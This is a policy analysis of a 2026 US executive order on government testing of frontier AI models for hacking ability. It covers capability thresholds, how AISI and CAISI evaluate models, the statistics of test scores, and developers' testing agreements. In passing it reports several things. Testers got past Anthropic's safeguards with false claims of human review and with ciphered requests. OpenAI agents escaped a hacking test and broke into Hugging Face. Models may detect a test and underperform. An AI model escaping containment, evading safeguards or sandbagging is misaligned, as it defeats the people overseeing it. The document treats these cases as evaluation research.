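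California's law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. At the federal level, contact about internal use is informal. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials sometimes intervene long before a release, but in this case they could do so only because the companies had told them about the work.

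### Updates and better tools

The order has no clause on updates to models the government has already reviewed. A compute threshold is poorly suited to them, because a small amount of extra training can matter. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model from the first row of the table on another 10^11 tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, or half a percent of the original training, but might noticeably improve its hacking. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned versions, according to a California Assembly analysis. The same model would need another 5 × 10^12 tokens to reach that threshold. The law that California did pass requires a new public report for any "substantially modified" model and leaves developers to explain how they decide what is substantial.

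Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months. If each monthly update required a new test against the capability threshold and began a new 30-day window, the model would be under review permanently. It would make more sense to retest only when a developer's own scores jump. Updates to models that were previously below the threshold are the most concerning, because the NSA already has a reason to keep watching models it has designated.

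Better tools can have the same effect without any change to the model. A *harness* is the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that tests should cover the model together with its harness, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government and has an interest in the threat looking large, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument. Agents that had struggled with their tasks got further by pooling partial exploits. A test of a single copy could have placed that model below a threshold that hundreds of copies working together would have crossed.

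The order, however, applies the label to "an AI model". De Mooy would extend it to whole systems of agents and hold whoever assembles and deploys a system accountable for it, along with whoever trained the model. That would be much more work, because thousands of companies build such systems and only a few train frontier models. The NSA could instead test each model with the best harness available and set the threshold somewhat low to allow for better harnesses later. More models would then exceed the threshold, including some that never become dangerous.

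### The proposal for independent assessors

All of these cases depend on the judgment of the NSA's Director. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider able to catch mistakes. The Director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

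As a remedy, the federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run on the government's behalf to do research that neither agencies nor private companies can do well alone. The Defense Department would choose some of these centres as assessors. Candidates include the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before agencies use them.

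An extra assessor adds delay and expense. The federation considers this manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Delay is probably the bigger problem. A developer that has agreed to 30 days will not want a second round of tests added to the end, so the assessors would have to work alongside the NSA or check its results afterwards. More people would also have access to an unreleased model. The NSA might reply that nobody else is able to do the testing. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models in this way. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate Federation of American Scientists paper, proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department, partly because such centres can compete with industry for staff in a way that ordinary government offices can't.

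A more serious doubt is whether these centres are independent. The federation points out that they don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a particular model ends up above the threshold. But they depend on the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four candidates, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory could probably tell the Director that a benchmark was badly designed or that somebody had misread a score. They seem less likely to tell their sponsor that the threshold was in the wrong place, and under the federation's plan a developer would still have nobody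 else to ask.

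## How government evaluators measure what a model can do

The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is secret, but its method is probably fairly conventional. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested models for hacking ability and published the test designs and scores. The NSA may use harder targets and secret knowledge of real attacks, but it still has to choose tasks, get a model's best performance on them and interpret the score.

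### Capability, safeguards and help for novices

A *capability test* measures the most a model can do. Evaluators turn off its safeguards, give it good tools and plenty of time, and count the tasks it completes. The threshold in the June order concerns "advanced cyber capabilities", so the NSA needs this kind of test.

A *safeguard test* measures how hard it is to get forbidden help from the version of a model that customers use. Testers send harmful requests, often using a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), and count how often the model complies. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a mediocre one with none, as long as nobody steals its weights or finds a jailbreak that works.

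An *uplift study* measures how much a model adds to what a novice can do. Researchers split beginners at random into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. If 4 of 40 people succeed without it and 14 of 40 succeed with it, the model has added 25 percentage points. Anthropic's anecdote about its untrained engineers and Mythos Preview was not an uplift study, because nobody counted how many similar engineers could have managed without the model. (Very few, one would guess.)

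Uplift studies are slow because someone has to recruit and supervise the novices. They are hard to replace for biological weapons, where a person has to do the laboratory work, but they are becoming less necessary for hacking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes agents that do much of the hacking themselves. If an agent can carry out an attack after one plain instruction, a capability test that starts from a plain instruction already measures roughly what a novice could do with the agent.

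### One evaluation from start to finish

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which is short enough to follow from start to finish.

Evaluators begin by defining a threat, which determines the rest of the evaluation. Here the threat was a person who directs the model to attack a company's software or network on its own. The model would need at least two skills: turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and going from initial access to part of a network to control of all of it.

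For the first skill, the testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is built on a recent vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model progresses from crashing the program to reading and writing memory it should not be able to access, then to controlling what the program does next, and finally to running any code it chooses. For the second skill, the testers used The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network of about 20 machines on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

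Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when the evaluators tested it, and they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. The test conditions also differed between models, because the evaluators had turned off system-level safeguards on the American models they used for comparison. But Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so the difference probably did not lower its results much.

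Evaluators then try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. Kimi K3 got ten attempts at the network, with up to 100 million tokens in each. In earlier runs on the same network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Results also depend on the software around the model. The Decoder reported that AISI has acknowledged its tests may slightly underestimate open models because it had not tuned the tests for them. Evaluators therefore learn more from a success than from a failure, since another team with better tools or more patience might complete the failed task.

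Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without reaching the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, so the benchmark evidently gives credit for lower levels. On the network, it reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

Those numbers mean little without comparisons. The most capable American models reached the top rung on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and got to step 28.5 on the network. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. With so few tasks, the eight-point gap between the two open models on ExploitBench could be luck, but the same model also did better on the network test. The only human comparison is the testers' own 20-hour estimate for the network.

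The testers wrote that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models, but that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They repeated AISI's earlier caveats about the lack of defenders and noted that The Last Ones contains a deliberate way in. An official who wanted to know whether Kimi K3 was "dangerous" could find support for either answer, because it took over a network but never wrote a complete exploit for Chrome's engine.

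### CAISI's results on DeepSeek and on American models

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek was broader and gave more attention to safeguards. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, compared with 8% for the American models. It also reports that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to be *hijacked*, meaning that malicious prompts got them to carry out tasks such as phishing or stealing data.

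These two results concern different victims. Hijacking endangers the business that deploys the agent, which gives that business a good reason to choose another model. The jailbreak figure is a weaker guide to what determined criminals can do, because they can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards regardless of its score.

Some of what CAISI measured had little to do with danger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, which can't be measured by testing a model. CAISI later checked how far Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages.

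CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek again in April, testing V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. It ran American models on the same tasks, so the report is also one of the better public sources on them. Seven of the benchmarks appear below.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
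| PortBench | Port software tools to another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and PhD-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

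To combine scores like these, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

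CAISI compared ratings of this kind over time to reach its main finding, that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched rivals that were only two months old. The results in the table may explain the difference. V4 Pro kept up on science questions and mathematics, where most models now score above 90%, but fell well behind on hacking, porting and abstract reasoning. CAISI had committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Open models show a similar lag on AISI's network test, about seven months according to The Decoder.

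An overall rating is a poor guide to whether a model is above a hacking threshold, though, because CAISI weights the five subjects equally and hacking counts for only a fifth of the total. V4 Pro has a slightly higher rating than the small American model GPT-5.4 mini (800 against 749), but both scored 32% on the hacking puzzles. CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's puzzle score from a subset of the puzzles.

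ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that CAISI has since stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

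### The British test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The best recent public evidence therefore comes from AISI in London. The Last Ones had become too easy for the leading models by the summer, so AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, so a model had to find a route the designers did not know about.

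OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
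| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its networks before.

GPT-6 Astra's row covers only completed runs. Leaving out the other runs is harmless if they stopped because a server crashed, but it makes the model look better than it is if they stopped because the model got stuck. No runs are missing from GPT-6.2 Astra's record.

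Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the evaluators made a setup error that gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The error weakens any claim about how the models would do against Zero Energy as its designers intended it. It does much less to explain the difference between the models, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still made no progress.

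AISI said that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the level above "High" in the company's safety rules. Under those rules, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides decent evidence for the second ability but little evidence for the first, because it is one simulated network.

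A private evaluator had reached a more cautious result on GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and each team built its own targets. On Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The Astra models may therefore have improved much more at finding a way through a network than at doing it undetected. Since there was nobody to evade in Zero Energy, a company with an alert security team has somewhat more reason for hope than the 12 out of 12 result suggests.

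### What the federal guidance asks of evaluators

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft advice on running tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers only part of what the NSA has to do. It is voluntary and is meant for the technical staff of developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators.

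Evaluators should first write down what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that can measure it, then run the tests carefully, and finally analyse and report the results so that others can judge them. Results can go wrong at each stage. For its DeepSeek V4 report, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model properly. It gave every model the same agent software and token budget. It also warned that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. A gap between CAISI's score for one model and a company's score for another would therefore partly reflect those differences.

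NIST published a companion, AI 800-3, on the statistics. It recommends a technique (generalised linear mixed models) that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model, and demonstrates it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The technique helps distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions that the evaluators might have asked. Accuracy on the larger set is more uncertain, and it's usually what people care about.

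Both documents are mainly about automated benchmarks. Tests of agents attacking a computer network are harder to standardise. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, left these and safeguard tests out of its July best-practice document because they raise further questions about how reliable an agent is and how to set up its tools and test environment. It noted that many of the same practices still apply, but the tests closest to the June order's concerns have the least settled methods.

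In October, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued guidance on containing models. They urged developers to strengthen their *sandboxes*, the isolated environments where they test models, and recommended independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This guidance is also voluntary, but it is the federal government's most detailed advice on containment. Since the NSA helped to write it, a developer could reasonably ask whether the agency's own test environments meet it.

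### When a score can settle a threshold

Suppose officials decide that a model is covered if it can solve at least 60% of a certain kind of hacking task. They test a new model on 40 of these tasks and it solves 26, or 65%, so the model appears to be covered.

But another 40 tasks of the same kind might have suited the model a little better or worse. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, is

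p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here the square root is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 0.075, and 1.96 times that is about 0.15. The interval runs from about 50% to 80%. Since 60% is well inside it, the test cannot tell which side of the threshold the model is on. If the model kept scoring 65%, the officials would need about 350 tasks before the bottom of the interval rose above 60%. ExploitBench has 41. CAISI's collection of hacking puzzles has 285, enough to put a margin of about five points either way on GPT-5.5's 71%.

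The officials could avoid the difficulty by defining the threshold as a score of 60% on those 40 tasks. A score of 65% would then be above the threshold, though luck in how the model performed that day could still have affected the result. But passing the threshold would no longer establish how dangerous the model is, only how well it did on those tasks.

Otherwise they have to decide how to treat a model when the evidence is unclear. This model would be covered under a rule that includes every model unless the evidence shows it is clearly below 60%, but not under a rule that includes only models shown to be clearly above. Neither rule is more scientific, and the choice depends on whether the government is more worried about missing a dangerous model or delaying a harmless one. The June order doesn't specify which rule applies, though this could easily matter more to a developer than exactly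 where the threshold is set.

Another problem is that the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9^10), and so about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. The table shows how fast the chance of success rises with more attempts.

| Attempts | Model that succeeds 2% of the time | 10% of the time | 30% of the time |
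|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

After one attempt, an evaluator would probably write that the model with a 10% success rate cannot do the task. After 50, the evaluator would almost certainly write that it can. In a real test, Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, there was about a one in three chance that the testers would have seen no successes and published a more reassuring report. With one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are much firmer evidence, but its true rate could still plausibly be as low as about 74%.

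The number of attempts evaluators should allow depends on what an attacker can afford. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 runs of the cheaper model. If the cheaper model succeeded in only 2% of runs, there would be a 76% chance of at least one success in those 71 runs. Against a real company, however, the failed runs might set off alarms and get the attacker locked out, which is one reason the lack of defenders in these tests matters so much.

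The attempts may not be independent. If a model fails because it doesn't know an essential fact, it may fail the same way on all 50. Evaluators should report the success rate per attempt as well as whether the model ever succeeded, so that readers can estimate the chance of success in their own circumstances.

The same calculation applies to safeguards. If GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate meant that each new jailbreak had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten of them would have a 59% chance of getting through. Real attackers will succeed less often if OpenAI notices them and closes their accounts, and more often if they are more skilled than the people who wrote the test.

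### What limits the findings

Evaluators often have little time to test a model. The Kimi K3 report came out a week after the model, and the model's overall hacking rating rested on a single benchmark, so CAISI gave that rating a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for its Zero Energy test from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs at the median of 15.4 hours add up to about 185 hours, roughly twice the 96 hours in four days, so the testers must have run several at once. Even thirty days would be too short to design a new test like Zero Energy. Evaluators therefore build their tests before the model arrives, automate what they can, and call early results preliminary. This works only if they correctly guess, months ahead, what the next model will be able to do.

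Evaluators often underestimate how hard a test needs to be, and then every good model gets nearly full marks. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, which makes them look nearly equal, but a harder test called Zero Energy separated them completely. RAND suggests that capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a prepared program to find hidden text, may also be approaching this point. Evaluators can respond by setting harder tasks, and RAND recommends environments with active defenders. But Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models beat it on first use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Giving partial credit for each step a model completes also helps, because it shows improvement long before the model can finish the whole attack.

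A model can also score well by remembering answers, because published tasks and their solutions may end up in its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to the consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have memorised the original answers, or the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how well the model could exploit recent vulnerabilities.

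The usual defence is to keep tasks private, as CAISI does with PortBench. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a wider NIST programme that takes the same approach, starting with models that handle images as well as text. Tasks are harder to keep private when an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's service, because they pass through the developer's computers. This is a problem for CAISI and would be a much bigger one for the NSA, which can hardly send classified tasks to a company's ordinary servers. This may be partly why the framework reportedly calls for high-security environments.

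A classified benchmark should be very well protected against leaks, but outsiders cannot catch mistakes in it, which is the drawback the Federation of American Scientists objected to. The public knows about the setup error in Zero Energy because AISI published it.

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It might follow rules more carefully than it would in real use, which would make its safeguards look more effective than they are, or it might do worse at a dangerous task than it could, which would hide an ability. Evaluators try to make their tests resemble ordinary work, vary how artificial the situation looks to see whether the results change, and read the transcripts for signs that the model had detected the test. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its score rises by more than so little training should explain, the original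 may have been underperforming. This training requires deeper access than customers get, and evaluators can have that access only if the developer agrees.

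## What a company does between first contact and release

A developer that takes part has to ask whether its model is covered, agree on terms, give testers access, deal with what they find and help choose the first outside users. The June order covers these steps in about a hundred words, and press reports on the framework add a few details, mostly about security. The best guide to the rest is probably the testing agreements that CAISI has signed with developers since 2024. Just before the White House briefed companies on 4 August, Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

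### Asking whether a model is covered

Item (i) of the order lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" about a model still in development. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects that developers of models with significant hacking-related abilities will need to do this, because the benchmark is classified.

The order doesn't name an office to contact. The NSA's Director makes the decision, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that the name changed because Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently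 asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A developer that calls the centre may therefore also be talking to the White House.

The largest developers already know whom to contact. A White House official told Axios in August that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But people briefed on the framework expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

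When a company first contacts the government, it would do well to share the model's scores on public hacking tests, its estimate of how much those scores might still rise, and the dates on which it hopes to release the model to partners and to the public. The government especially needs the partner date because the 30-day window depends on it.

### Agreeing terms

The order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, which are presumably in the unpublished framework. CAISI's agreements are the closest public equivalent, though NIST has described them only in outline.

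OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what the two parties intended to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding, which means the government could not have sued under them if a company withheld a model. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also work with each company on research into measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

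The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 also cover testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The legal form of the three newer agreements is less certain because NIST calls them only "agreements".

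According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), CAISI's staff were then told to take the announcement off the web within days, with no explanation, and officials would not say on the record whether the testing was continuing. It probably was, since the centre still lists voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks.

NIST's announcements don't cover who owns the results of a test, who may reuse a method the two sides develop together, or how a company leaves. Leaving should be easy, because the memorandum is non-binding and the company can just stop sending models. Protecting secrets is harder, since a non-binding promise is a weak guarantee for something as valuable as an unreleased model. The federal Trade Secrets Act gives a company some protection by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose the company's trade secrets without authority, although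 prosecuting the employee wouldn't undo the disclosure.

A company that wanted firmer terms could ask for a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner agree in advance who will own what they produce. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation. NIST has not announced any such agreement between CAISI and a frontier developer.

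It is unclear how these agreements fit with the framework. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and its remit includes biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, while the order's benchmark is classified and covers only hacking. CAISI's access can continue after release, while the order's access period ends when trusted partners get the model. A developer with both arrangements could have the NSA testing its model for hacking and CAISI testing it for biological risks in the same month. The developer would presumably prefer to deal with one team, which would be possible under the clause that lets evaluators from other agencies join CAISI's tests.

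Officials disagreed about which agency should lead such a team. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, some in the administration favoured routing the testing through the NSA, while others argued that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI had roughly 30 people, including managers. If its five partner companies each finished a model in the same month, it would have about six people per model.

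### Handing over the model

Item (ii) of the order provides for access but doesn't describe it. NIST wrote in May that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which gives a better idea of what companies supply.

Testing an unprotected version of the model makes extra work for the company, which has to prepare that version, keep it apart from everything customers use, and record who accesses it. This version is also probably the most dangerous thing the company has, so engineers will want as few copies as possible. If the evaluators also want to test the safeguards, they need a second version with the planned filters, and those filters may not be finished a month before partners get the model.

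The developer doesn't want to give away the model's parameters, and the evaluators don't want the developer to see classified test questions. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined to research this problem, and NIST's *Announcement* describes the agreement's aim as rigorous testing when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. One approach is to run the model and the questions together inside hardware that neither side can inspect and that releases only the scores. This would suit a benchmark with right and wrong answers but would work less well for a long simulated attack, where evaluators learn a great deal by reading what the model did.

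### Answering the evaluators' questions

Neither the order nor the reports on the framework describe this step, so the following is inferred from how the tests work. Evaluators need to know which settings and tools bring out the model's best performance, whether its training data included any public test questions, and what the company's own testers found. Under CAISI's agreements, some of the questions may come from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

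The developer has mixed incentives. If its engineers help the evaluators get the most out of the model, the model is more likely to cross the threshold, which would bring a review window and a restricted first release. If they answer slowly or vaguely, the model may look weaker than it is, and the order lists no penalty for such answers. A company that expects to send the government a new model every few months still has some reason to be candid, because evaluators would eventually notice if its models always performed better after release than in testing.

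### Findings and fixes

Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". NIST expects CAISI's agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", but neither arrangement requires a developer to change anything.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what government testers had found in their products. OpenAI's account covered ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and browse websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. The flaws looked useless to an attacker on their own because of the product's other protections, but CAISI's testers combined them with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI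 fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic let CAISI and its British counterpart attack the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. The testers got past early versions by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and by hiding harmful requests in ciphers. Anthropic fixed those weaknesses, but another jailbreak disguised whole conversations so well that the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

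These examples usefully show what a company gets out of testing, but they are the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to write about a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided to leave unfixed. All the flaws were in safeguards or in the software around a model, which engineers can change fairly quickly. But if testing finds that the model itself is very good at hacking, engineers can't easily train that ability away without also making the model worse at ordinary programming, so the realistic responses are stronger filters and a narrower release.

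Public sources for 2026 give more detail about who saw a model than about what they found. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 was released on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Officials also worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had put under export controls in June. Forlini doesn't report any specific flaw or repair in these cases. CAISI, which might have supplied such details, has stopped publishing.

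### Choosing trusted partners

The order doesn't define the trusted partners that get a covered model before the public does, but its aims suggest software companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If a bank gets the model 30 days early, it can use that time to look for flaws in its own systems before criminals can use the same model to look for them. It also gets a month's practice with a new product before its competitors, which even a company with little interest in security might want.

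The developer and the government choose the partners together, apparently from the developer's customer lists. A large bank that already buys from OpenAI would then have a good chance of being chosen. A rural water company that has never bought a frontier model would not be on those lists, though it might still get access with CISA's help.

Nobody has published criteria for choosing which organisations get access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear even whether a foreign government could qualify. Computing power also limits how many organisations can have access. When the White House objected in April to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, one of its concerns was whether the company could serve them all as well as the government. A trustworthy organisation might therefore be left out because the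 developer doesn't have the computing power to serve it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA, publish "function-based criteria" for trusted partners. Presumably these would depend on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid or maintaining software that millions of people use, and on whether it can keep the model secure. The federation argues that without criteria nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. Published criteria would also make it harder for officials to favour a friendly company or for a developer to present its biggest customers as the most important defenders.

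Some choices about who gets a model first may depend on secret information. If the NSA's tests show that a model is unusually good at breaking into one brand of industrial controller, the manufacturer should get the model first, and the government wouldn't want to announce why. That seems to justify keeping some individual decisions private, but it does little to justify having no public criteria. A harder problem is that criteria would determine who qualifies but not who comes first when 500 organisations qualify and the developer can serve only 100.

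Partners also need somewhere to report the flaws they find, because many will be in other people's software. The order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for this within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The White House launched it in the summer of 2026 as GOLD EAGLE, which The Next Web calls the companion piece to the framework. According to the order's text on the White House website, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for flaws, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which repairs are most urgent and how to distribute them. If twenty partners use the same model to scan the same web server software, they will probably find many of the same bugs, and without coordination its maintainers might get twenty reports of each. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi,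 Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden suggest that developers get involved early so that they can influence how the clearinghouse works. Developers may hesitate, partly because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, and partly because the NSA, which the order names as an adviser to the clearinghouse, uses such flaws in its own spying.

### An invented timeline

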